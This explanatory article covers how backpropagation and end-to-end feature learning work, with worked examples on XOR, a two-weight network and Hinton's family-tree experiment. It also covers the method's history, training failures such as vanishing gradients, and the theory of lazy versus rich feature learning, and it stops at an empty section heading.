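# Backpropagation and end-to-end feature learning: why neural networks perform well and are hard to interpret

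## What features, parameters and assumptions are

A neural network is a mathematical function, built in layers and containing many adjustable constants, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Engineers find good values for the constants by training the network, which means running it on examples, measuring the error, and changing all the constants together to reduce it. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes how a small change in each constant would affect the error. Because training adjusts constants in every layer, it also shapes the intermediate quantities that the network computes between input and output. In older systems, a person had to design those quantities. Researchers call the newer practice end-to-end feature learning, and the resulting systems have a reputation for being accurate but hard to interpret.

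### Models, parameters and loss

In machine learning, a model is a function from inputs to outputs with some numbers still to be set. These numbers are its parameters, and a parameter that multiplies another quantity is a weight. The training set is the collection of examples, usually with the right answers attached, that a computer uses to find values for the parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training means searching for parameter values that make the loss small. People hold back a separate test set for the final check because a model could memorise its training examples, score perfectly on them, and still fail on new ones (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*).

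Stanford's *non linear features*, a set of course slides, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The training set pairs the inputs 1, 2 and 4 with the outputs 1, 3 and 3, and the model is a straight line, w₀ + w₁x. The squared errors add up to 1.84 with weights of 2 and 0.2. They add up to 1.14 with weights of 1 and 0.57, and no other straight line does noticeably better. For a new input of 3, the trained model predicts 2.71.

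The straight line is one case of a more general form:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(x)

Each φⱼ(x) is a feature, a quantity computed from the input that later steps of the model use. For example, "there is an edge here" is a feature of an image. The function φ that turns a raw input into its list of features is the feature map. The straight line has two features, the constant 1 and x itself. Adding x² lets the same procedure fit a parabola. The model then curves in x but remains linear in its weights, which keeps training easy. Hanada derives a formula for the single best set of weights when the loss is squared error and no feature merely repeats the others.

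### The XOR problem

How well a model can do therefore depends on its list of features. The standard demonstration uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and the label to predict is their product, x₁x₂. The label is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Computer scientists call this XOR, for "exclusive or".

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and a linear rule answers +1 if w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative. To answer +1 whenever x₁ and x₂ agree, the rule needs w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₀ − w₁ − w₂ > 0. Adding these inequalities shows that w₀ must be positive. To answer −1 whenever they differ, it needs w₀ + w₁ − w₂ < 0 and w₀ − w₁ + w₂ < 0, which add up to show that w₀ must be negative. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so more data or computing time will not help.

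With one added feature, x₃ = x₁x₂, a weight of 1 on x₃ and 0 on everything else gets all four cases right. Oregon State University's *Insperable Case and Feature Engineering* makes the general point that whether a dataset is separable depends on the feature map. The boundary here is flat in the space of features but bends in the space of the original inputs.

Once x₁x₂ is included as a feature, the weights are very easy to learn. The perceptron, a training rule from the 1950s, starts with all weights at zero and, after each mistake, adds the example's features multiplied by its label to the weights. On the raw XOR inputs, it never settles on final weights. With x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ as the features, it makes at most three mistakes, according to a bound given by Oregon State University. In one pass through the examples, in the order of the university's table, it makes two mistakes and ends with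 weights of 0, 0 and 2.

Someone who already knew the answer supplied the feature x₁x₂. It is the label itself, so XOR makes adding features by hand look easier than it is in real problems. In Hanada's example, a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers. These have about 450 million pairwise products, and there is no particular reason to expect any of them to identify dogs.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrate the difficulty with Samoyeds, a white, wolf-like breed of dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds can differ at almost every pixel if the dogs are in different poses against different backgrounds, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can have nearly identical pixels. A useful feature has to depend on what separates the two animals and not on their pose. Most people can tell a dog from a wolf, but they cannot write down the steps they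 use.

### Three ways to build a predictor

For decades the usual answer was to have experts design the features and then train a linear classifier on top, so people fixed φ and the data determined only w. A FutureLearn lesson on computer vision shows how hard this design work is, even for an edge detector. If an edge is a place where the colour changes sharply, someone must choose how sharply, and that threshold may fail on the next picture. An object in front of a background of its own colour has no visible edge, and a patterned object has dozens of edges that are not its outline. Outlines may not even be the right thing to look for.

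A kernel method spares people some of this work. It compares examples using a similarity score, which amounts to using a large generic list of features instead of a tailored one. A person still chooses the score, and therefore the feature map, before training starts, and the data then determine the weights on the features.

A different tradition starts from probability. Here people write down an assumption about how the data arise, and the data fill in the numbers. Naive Bayes, long a standard method for spam filters, is the simplest example. To judge how probable a label y is for an input x, it multiplies:

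P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × …

The multiplication is valid only if the inputs are independent of one another within each class. For a spam filter, this would mean that, among spam messages, the presence of "prize" tells you nothing about the presence of "winner". In fact the two words tend to appear together, so the model counts what is really one piece of evidence twice. People choose the list of inputs and the independence assumption, then estimate the individual probabilities from the data by counting, for example, what fraction of the spam contained "prize".

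XOR defeats naive Bayes completely. Among the examples labelled +1, x₁ is positive half the time, and so is x₂. Among the examples labelled −1 the fractions are the same. Every factor equals one half and the model returns even odds for all four inputs. All the information lies in how the two inputs go together, and the independence assumption rules exactly that out. (Hand the model x₁x₂ as a third input and it works perfectly, which leads back to the question of who supplies the feature.)

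The Gaussian mixture is a more flexible probability model in which the data come from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the examples. People fix the bell shape and, in the basic version, the number of clouds. The data determine the rest by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. To classify a new input, one can fit a separate mixture to each class and pick the class whose mixture gives the input the highest probability.

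A person chooses the number of clouds per class, and on XOR that choice determines whether the model succeeds. One round cloud per class fails because both clouds end up centred on the origin with the same width, while two narrow clouds per class, one on each point, succeed. Hanada works through an example with a single bell curve, where the data determine the mean and the width, but cautions that in practice people usually do not know the right form and have to find a reasonable one.

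A neural network learns the feature map itself. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, writes the model as f(x; θ, w) = φ(x; θ)ᵀw. This is the earlier weighted sum, except that φ now has parameters θ. Training "end to end" means adjusting θ and w together to reduce one final loss.

The feature map of a network consists of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The units between input and output are called hidden units. *Feedforward Deep Networks*,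 an earlier draft of the same chapter, explains that they are called hidden because nobody knows their correct values, since the training set contains only inputs and answers.

Two hidden units are enough for XOR. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and let the output be h₁ + h₂ − 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
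| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The two inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ both map to h₁ = h₂ = 0, and a linear rule can then compute the output from h₁ and h₂. Cinar and Gaussier, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, reproduce a textbook solution that also relies on mapping these two inputs to one point. The network never computes x₁x₂ as a feature. A different pair of features, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), gives the same four answers with 1 − h₁ − h₂ as the output.

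Those weights were worked out by hand, but training has to find its own and may not succeed. Hanada trained a network with two ReLU hidden units on XOR, with inputs coded as 0 and 1 and a smooth S-shaped function on the output. Each run started from random weights and took 100,000 steps. Although the network has nine parameters and only four examples to fit, only about one run in every three or four gave a good result. The linear model is guaranteed to have a single best solution, and that guarantee is lost when φ has its own parameters. In practice, the loss matters less than one might expect, because LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality, wherever they start.

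People who train a network still choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, the nonlinearity, the loss, and the labelled examples. Training also involves assumptions about probability. Hanada shows that minimising squared error amounts to assuming that errors around the model's output are normally distributed with equal variance. But people don't have to assume that the inputs are independent or specify the distribution they come from, and they don't write the features themselves. LeCun and colleagues call this last point the key aspect of deep learning.

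Learned features do not guarantee accuracy. Hanada's toy network for recognising handwritten digits has only four units in each hidden layer and classifies a little over 80% of images correctly. A linear classifier applied directly to the 784 pixels gets about 90%. A network needs more hidden units for its learned features to beat the linear classifier; with a few hundred, accuracy is about 95–98%.

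### Two kinds of opacity

The linear solution to XOR is easy to understand. Its only nonzero weight is on x₁x₂, so each answer depends only on whether the inputs agree or differ. A small naive Bayes model is just as easy to understand, since each of its parameters is a fraction that anyone can check by counting training examples. The nine-parameter network already takes some work to understand, and modern language models have billions of parameters.

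*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Sogaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity that people tend to confuse. A model has inference-opacity when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity when they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced its weights.

Neural networks may be accurate and hard to interpret for the same reason, which is that they learn their features from data. The features would work well because they fit the task rather than an engineer's guess about it, and they would be hard to interpret because nothing in training required them to match human concepts. Another possibility is that networks are hard to interpret mainly because they are enormous, and a hand-built model of the same size would be just as hard to interpret. If the first explanation is right, making the networks' features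 easier to interpret should reduce their accuracy.

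## How backpropagation computes the change to every weight

To train a network end to end, a computer has to work out how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. This rate is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and the list of derivatives for all the weights is the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient, and gradient descent then uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

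### One step with numbers

A network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights is enough to show the method:

h = ReLU(w₁x)

y = w₂h

Here h is the feature, and w₂ determines how the output depends on it. Suppose the input x is 1, the target output t is 2, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The loss is half the squared error, E = ½(y − t)².

The forward pass runs the network from input to output. It gives h = 0.5 and y = 1, so the loss is 0.5.

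The backward pass starts from the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − t, which is −1, so a slightly larger y would mean a smaller loss. The other derivatives follow from the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change multiply along a chain of dependencies:

- ∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- ∂E/∂h = (y − t) × w₂ = −1 × 2 = −2
- ∂E/∂w₁ = ∂E/∂h × (slope of the ReLU) × x = −2 × 1 × 1 = −2

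Both gradients are negative, so both weights should rise. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ goes up by 0.2 to 0.7 and w₂ goes up by 0.05 to 2.05. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

The step has to be small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. With a step size of 1, both weights would become 2.5, the output would rise to 6.25, and the loss to about 9.

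As long as the hidden unit is active, the gradient for w₁ is (y − t) × w₂ × x. It contains w₂, so the change to the feature depends on how the output currently uses that feature. If w₂ were −2 instead of 2, the output would be −1 and the gradient for w₁ would be +6, so w₁ would decrease. If w₂ were 0, w₁ would not change. The gradient for w₂ in turn contains h, so the network learns the features and the rule that uses them jointly, with the change to each depending on the current state of the other.

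In a system with hand-built features, w₁ would stay at 0.5 and only w₂ would move. The same step would give an output of 1.025 and a loss of about 0.48, so most of the improvement in this example comes from changing the feature. With more steps, changing w₂ alone would work just as well, because w₂ = 4 gives the right output. This is possible only because there is a single example to fit.

### The general rule

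The same calculation works for any number of layers and units. Take a unit j that receives inputs from units i in the layer below and sends its output to units k in the layer above. Write wⱼᵢ for the weight from i to j, bⱼ for the bias of unit j, and g for the nonlinear function. The forward pass computes

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢaᵢ + bⱼ and aⱼ = g(zⱼ)

for each layer in turn, where zⱼ is the unit's total input and aⱼ is its output. In the first layer, the aᵢ are the raw inputs.

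The backward pass computes an error signal for each unit, δⱼ = ∂E/∂zⱼ, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total input. For an output unit with target tⱼ and half the squared error as the loss, it is

δⱼ = (aⱼ − tⱼ) × g′(zⱼ)

where g′ is the slope of g. For a hidden unit, it is

δⱼ = g′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

The gradients and the updates are then

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼaᵢ and ∂E/∂bⱼ = δⱼ

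wⱼᵢ ← wⱼᵢ − ηδⱼaᵢ and bⱼ ← bⱼ − ηδⱼ

where η is the step size, which engineers call the learning rate.

The formula for hidden units is the most important because it filled a gap. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, notes that networks without hidden units already had a simple, guaranteed learning rule, but networks with them had nothing as powerful. A hidden unit has no target, so the formula adds up the unit's effects on the layer above. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two units through weights of 3 and −1, and those units have error signals of 0.2 and 0.5. The sum is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so increasing the hidden unit's output would raise the loss slightly, even though the effect through the second unit alone would lower it.

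The change to each weight is the product of the learning rate, the error signal of the unit the weight leads to and the output of the unit below. The error signal depends only on the slopes of the activation functions, the weights higher up and the error at the output, so no term in the update measures whether a person could understand the resulting feature.

With more than one training example, the gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the separate examples. A program can add them up over the whole training set before changing any weights, or it can update the weights after every example. Engineers now usually update after each small random batch. They also often use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous weight change to the next one. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, compares this to a ball bearing rolling down the surface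 of the loss through a thick liquid.

### Why the gradient is cheap

A simpler way to estimate a gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the difference in the loss. In the example above, raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.498002. Dividing the change in the loss by the change in the weight gives −1.998, close to the true value of −2.

This method, called finite differences, needs a separate forward pass for every weight, plus one for comparison. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) identify the number of passes as the main obstacle to using the method for deep learning, where models can have millions or billions of weights. The estimates also contain rounding errors, but Baydin and colleagues think neural networks could tolerate them.

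Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication, wⱼᵢ × aᵢ. The backward pass needs two more per weight, one to send the error signal to the layer below and one to compute the weight's gradient. Together, the two passes take about three multiplications per weight, compared with one for the forward pass alone, however many weights the network has.

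In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) gets the same factor of three for any calculation built from additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications. He also quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. The exact ratio depends on the calculation and on what one counts, but it does not grow with the number of weights. Griewank calls this the cheap gradient principle.

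For a network with a billion weights whose forward pass takes a tenth of a second, finite differences would need more than three years for a single update, while backpropagation would need about a third of a second. Doubling the size of the network would roughly double the time for backpropagation but quadruple it for finite differences, which would need twice as many passes, each taking twice as long.

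Backpropagation is efficient because of the order in which it calculates. An input affects the loss along every path from it to the output, and the chain rule requires adding up the contributions of all the paths. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, there are 100¹⁰ paths from any one input to any one output. Backpropagation combines a unit's effects on the loss along all the paths above it into one number, δⱼ, and reuses that number for every connection entering the unit from below. It therefore processes each connection only once, and there are about 90,000 connections between those ten layers.

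Backpropagation's efficiency depends on differentiating a single final number. Griewank shows that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of quantities whose gradients are needed, and that no method can avoid this in general. A network with 1,000 outputs can be trained efficiently because the loss combines all 1,000 errors into one number. Computing a separate gradient for each output could take up to 1,000 times as much computation.

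Backpropagation also needs a lot of memory. The gradient for w₂ in the worked example contains h, so the computer has to keep h from the forward pass until the backward pass uses it. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) calls the record of such intermediate results a "tape". *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains that when the tape is too long to store, the program can keep only some of the values and recompute the others when they are needed. According to Griewank, a good compromise between storing and recomputing can reduce memory use by orders of magnitude.

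Engineers now rarely derive these gradients by hand. Backpropagation is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in a program. Baydin and colleagues describe how software such as PyTorch brought this technique into everyday machine learning. An engineer writes the forward pass, including any loops and branches, and the software produces the backward pass. Engineers can therefore try a new arrangement of layers without deriving new gradients, as long as the operations have usable slopes.

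### Who invented it

Around 1960, Frank Rosenblatt, who developed the perceptron, worked with networks that had a hidden layer. According to *backstory of backpropagation*, he usually set the first layer's connections at random, kept them fixed, and trained only the second layer. He also tried to train both layers by sending errors backwards with improvised rules, and he coined the phrase "back-propagating error correction" for this. But the units in these networks output either 0 or 1. The slope of this output is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the chain rule gives no useful gradient.

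Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the modern algorithm in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how small rounding errors during a long calculation affect the final result, which is the same mathematical problem as finding how small changes in weights affect a loss. Griewank reports that Linnainmaa did not present his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and that it attracted little attention until the late 1980s. Griewank also credits Gerardi Ostrowski with using the idea in chemical engineering about five years before Linnainmaa.

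Paul Werbos connected the method to neural networks. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, finds only a preliminary discussion in his 1974 doctoral thesis and credits his 1981 paper with the first application to neural networks. The essay on the method's history, however, says he had the algorithm in 1971 and spent about ten years trying to publish it.

David Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982 without knowing of this work. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short paper in *Nature*, made it popular and mentions that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. Hinton agreed in an interview published in 2018 that many people had invented backpropagation before 1986. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), he saw his contribution as showing that the method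 could learn representations, meaning useful patterns of activity in the hidden units.

### The family-tree experiment

One of the networks in the *Nature* paper learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It had two hidden units and went through all 64 possible inputs 1,425 times during training. In the trained network, each hidden unit's weights on mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted sum of a symmetrical input is always zero. The three pairs of weights have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, so the weighted sum of an asymmetrical input is never zero.

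The better-known experiment used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees had the same structure, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The data contained 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, it had to turn on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

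Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no hints about who was related to whom. The people's units fed into a group of six hidden units, and the relationships' units fed into another six. Both groups fed into a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. Because the first group had only six units for 24 people, the network could not give each person a separate hidden unit there.

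Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the facts, held out four, and then examined the weights from the 24 people to the first group of six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italian people. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 encoded their branch of the family. Most of the other units did not distinguish nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced similar patterns. This allowed the network to use much of the same computation for both families.

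None of these features was in the input, and nobody had told the network that generations or branches mattered. In his longer account, Hinton adds that unit 2 represented the middle generation with an intermediate level of activity. He also notes that the units did not encode the sex of the first person, although one might expect them to. He explains that the network didn't need this information, since the word "aunt" determines that the answer is a woman, whoever the first person is. One of the six relationship units encoded the sex of the answer.

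The network was tested on only four held-out facts, and the *Nature* paper reports that it got all four right. Hinton reports two training runs from different random weights, one that got all four right and one that got three. Seven out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people, but it is too little data to estimate an accuracy. The test does rule out the explanation that the network learned only direct correlations between inputs and outputs. In training, the first person in each held-out fact had never appeared with the correct answer, so those correlations would have counted against that answer.

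The experiment is good evidence that backpropagation can produce features that people understand, but the conditions were favourable. Each group had only six units to inspect, and the researchers knew the family trees, so they could recognise when a unit represented generation. Even so, neither account gives a simple label for the other three units in the people's group.

To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, a technique called weight decay. A weight could then stay large only if it kept reducing the error, so its final size showed how useful it was. Hinton reports that training without weight decay reached a negligible error after 573 passes through the data, but that the published weights came from 1,500 passes with it.

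Weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty for large weights to the loss, and this penalty can conflict with learning meaningful features. Hinton noticed that it sometimes made two units develop nearly identical weights, each half as large as one unit would need. Splitting a weight w into two weights of w/2 lowers the penalty because it reduces the sum of squares from w² to w²/2. Anyone examining the network then finds one feature spread over two units.

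Hinton compared the network's search for features to a scientist's search for terms, such as "acid" and "base", that make it possible to state laws. He added that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical laws that required heavy computation to make a prediction.

### Where the method fails

Training can fail even with an exact gradient, for example by getting stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm. They encountered bad local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections created paths around them. Hanada's XOR network, which failed in most runs, had only two hidden units. That is the minimum for XOR unless the inputs also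 connect directly to the output, in which case one is enough.

If two units in a layer have the same connections and start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain copies of each other. Hinton avoided this by starting with small random weights, between −0.3 and 0.3.

The size of the random weights matters much more in deep networks. A unit that adds up many inputs produces a large total unless the weights are small. If each ReLU unit has 1,000 inputs and the weights have a variance of 1, the typical total grows by a factor of about 22 with each layer, so it is enormous after ten layers. If the weights are too small, the totals shrink towards zero. The standard solution for ReLU networks is to give the weights a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps the typical total about the same size from layer to layer.

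The backward error signals have a similar problem, because the recursion multiplies them by a weight and a slope at every layer. Many early networks, including those of Rumelhart and colleagues, used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that keeps each unit's output a between 0 and 1. Its slope is a(1 − a), which is never more than 0.25. In a chain of ten logistic units connected by weights of 1, the slopes reduce the error signal to less than a millionth of its original size. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor at each layer is greater than 1, the signal explodes instead. For example, doubling at each of ten layers multiplies it by 1,024.

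Vanishing gradients affect the layers nearest the input most. The weights there barely change, so the later layers receive features that are still close to random, and much of the benefit of end-to-end training is lost.

A logistic unit's slope is even smaller when its output is near 0 or 1. At an output of 0.99, the slope is about 0.01. A unit's weights therefore change most when its output is near the middle of its range. In their chapter on error propagation, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they believed this helped keep learning stable. In a deep network, the small slope can also leave a unit stuck near 0 or 1, with almost no gradient to move it.

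ReLU's slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so an active unit's slope doesn't shrink the error signal, though the weights still rescale it. For negative inputs the slope is 0, so a unit can stop learning. If w₂ in the worked example is −2 instead, the gradient for w₁ is +6, and a step of size 0.1 moves w₁ from 0.5 to −0.1. The hidden unit then outputs 0 and both gradients are 0, so the loss, which has fallen from 4.5 to 2, can't fall any further. In a real network, other training examples may still activate the unit and allow its weights to change again.

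Normalization keeps the numbers in a useful range throughout training. A normalization layer subtracts the average from a set of values, divides by their spread, and then usually applies a learned scale and shift. The slope of a logistic unit is about 0.007 at a total input of 5 and about 0.2 at a total input of 1, so bringing typical inputs down from 5 to 1 makes the error signal at that layer about 30 times stronger. In ReLU networks, normalization mainly prevents the values from growing or shrinking as the weights change.

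Residual connections give the error signal a more direct route. An ordinary layer outputs F(a), a function of its input a, while a residual layer outputs a + F(a), so its derivative is 1 + F′(a) instead of F′(a). If F′(a) is 0.1 at each of ten layers, the ordinary network multiplies the error signal by one ten-billionth, but the residual network multiplies it by about 2.6. Together with normalization and careful starting weights, residual connections let engineers train networks with more than a hundred layers. The 1986 *Nature* paper already allowed connections to skip layers, and *backstory of backpropagation* finds residual connections in a book that Rosenblatt published in 1962.

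## How features form during training

A network starts training with random weights, so at first its hidden units compute random combinations of the input. Gradient descent can turn these into useful features, but it can also reduce the loss while barely changing the hidden units, which researchers call lazy training. They call training rich when the hidden features change substantially.

### Lazy and rich training

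If the weights change only a little, the output of a network is close to a linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) × ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θⱼ

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the output at x = 1 started at 1, and its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ were 2 and 0.5. The gradient step raised the weights by 0.2 and 0.05, so the approximation gives an output of 1 + 0.4 + 0.025 = 1.425. The true output was 1.435. The 0.01 difference is 0.2 × 0.05, the effect of changing both layers at once.

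The approximation is a weighted sum of fixed features, like the models with hand-built features. The features are the derivatives ∂f/∂θⱼ at the random starting weights, and training decides only how much of each to add. A network that stays close to this approximation is therefore a kernel method. Its similarity score is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θⱼ × ∂f(x′; θ₀)/∂θⱼ

The kernel determines how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another input. In the two-weight network, K(x, x′) is 4.25xx′ for positive inputs. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of −1, a step on x = 1 raises the output there by about 0.425 and the output at x = 2 by about 0.85.

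Whether a large network trains lazily depends mostly on how its output is scaled. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each contribute about +1 or −1 at random. Their sum is typically around 100, the square root of 10,000, so dividing it by 100 gives an output of ordinary size. If training has to raise this output by 1 and every unit's contribution rises equally, each has to rise by only 0.01. With a million units, the sum is divided by 1,000, and each contribution has to rise by only 0.001. As the number of units grows, the change in each hidden feature shrinks towards zero, even though the output still changes by 1.

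Dividing by 10,000 instead of 100 reverses this. Each unit then has to shift its contribution by 1 to raise the output by 1, so the features must change however many units there are. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two different limits of infinite width. Theorists studied the limit with the smaller divisor first because its mathematics is easy. Researchers disagree about the definition of feature learning, but they agree that it requires the hidden units' outputs to change, which does not happen in that limit.

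Lazy training does not require a wide network. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that nearly any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. They also made a two-layer ReLU network train lazily by giving it large random starting weights.

Simon and colleagues reproduced that demonstration, changing only the output multiplier. A "teacher" network with three hidden units labelled a set of two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" with 200 hidden units learned to match the labels. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the student's weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

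Someone inspecting the first student's weights could identify the teacher's three features, while the second student's weights would look much like its random starting weights. Feature learning makes the network easier to interpret in this example, but the example is favourable because it has only two inputs and three features, which the experimenters chose themselves.

Networks in practice are not always at the rich end. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, is close to lazy. If so, fine-tuning mostly reuses features that formed earlier.

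### The first large step

In the rich regime, one large gradient step is enough to move the hidden units towards something useful. Theorists usually study this step with artificial data whose labels depend on a single direction in the input:

y = g(w\* · x) + noise

The input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, w\* is a fixed vector of length 1, and g is a curve. The network has to find w\*. If d is 100, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with w\*, so the hidden units' weight vectors start almost at right angles to it.

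The backpropagation formula gives the first step. For each example, the change to the weights of hidden unit j is proportional to the error, the unit's output weight aⱼ, the slope of its activation function and the input. While the network's outputs are still small, the error on example i is roughly −yᵢ. Replacing the slope by its average gives

Δwⱼ ≈ constant × η × aⱼ × (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where n is the number of examples. The average of yᵢxᵢ is the same vector for every hidden unit. If g slopes upwards on average, inputs that point along w\* tend to have larger labels, so their contributions add up. In every other direction, positive and negative contributions cancel. All the hidden units therefore move along nearly the same line, by amounts that depend on their output weights.

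The cancellation is imperfect with limited data. If y is w\* · x and d is 100, 10,000 examples give w\* plus a random error about a tenth as long. With 100 examples, the error is about as long as w\*. Adding a vector of length 1 along w\* to a random weight vector of length 1 reduces the angle between the weight vector and w\* from about 90 degrees to about 45.

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact version of this argument. After the step, the first-layer weights equal the initial random weights, plus the shared term, plus a remainder that vanishes as the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples grow in proportion. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) restates the result.

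The mechanism fails when g has no average slope. If the label depends on the square of w\* · x, inputs on opposite sides of zero have the same label, so their contributions cancel. XOR has the same problem, since the average of yᵢxᵢ over its four inputs is zero. A ReLU network can still learn XOR because each unit is active on only some of the inputs, and its gradient averages over only those. The formula above omits the part of the gradient that contains this signal.

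Lobo and colleagues work out how the step changes the network's kernel. Theirs is the kernel one gets by holding the hidden layer fixed and training only the output weights. It measures the similarity of two inputs by how similarly the hidden units respond to them. With random hidden weights it treats all directions alike. After the step, they prove, it is very nearly the old kernel applied to stretched inputs:

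k₁(x, x′) ≈ k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x′), with Γ = A × I + B × w\*w\*ᵀ

The matrix I leaves every direction unchanged and w\*w\*ᵀ picks out the target direction, so inputs are stretched by √(A + B) along w\* and by √A in every other direction. If B is three times A, the stretch along w\* is twice as large as in any other direction. After this stretching, two inputs that differ along w\* are less similar than two that differ equally in an irrelevant direction.

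Kernel regression needs fewer examples to fit a function when the kernel has a larger eigenvalue for that function. For ReLU units, Lobo and colleagues find that the linear function along w\* gets an eigenvalue boost that the linear functions perpendicular to it do not. When B is three times A, the eigenvalue for the function along w\* becomes four times as large as the eigenvalues for the perpendicular ones. The function with the largest eigenvalue, which used to depend only on the length of the input, also gains a term in the square of w\* · x, which helps the output layer fit a curved g. No eigenvalue drops to zero, so the random features are still present but weighted differently.

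They compared the stretched kernel with a network of 400 hidden units, using 300 inputs and a curve made of a square, a straight line and a sine wave. As the number of training examples grew, the network's test error approached the kernel's. The kernel had an advantage because they built it using w\*, while the network had to find w\* from the data. The theorem covers only a single step, in a two-layer network, on normally distributed inputs with one relevant direction.

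Later steps can reinforce the first changes. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (2025), Göring, Nam and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden units on sparse parity. In this extension of XOR, the label is the product of a few of the inputs, and the network has to discover which ones. They used gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. Networks trained on fewer than a critical number of examples learned nothing about the right product, but alignment with it rose abruptly above that number.

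Göring and colleagues attribute what follows to a feedback loop. All the hidden units respond to the same remaining error, but a unit that is by chance better aligned with the task receives a larger update, which aligns it further. As it reduces the error, the other units have less to learn from, and weight decay becomes the main influence on their weights. With 1,000 training examples, a few units were strongly tied to the target while most had barely specialized. Their simplest theory, which assumes that all units follow one shared distribution and treats all inputs alike, predicted when learning would begin but badly underestimated how much the networks then improved. Letting the theory adjust the importance of each input separately corrected the underestimate.

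### Strong patterns before weak ones

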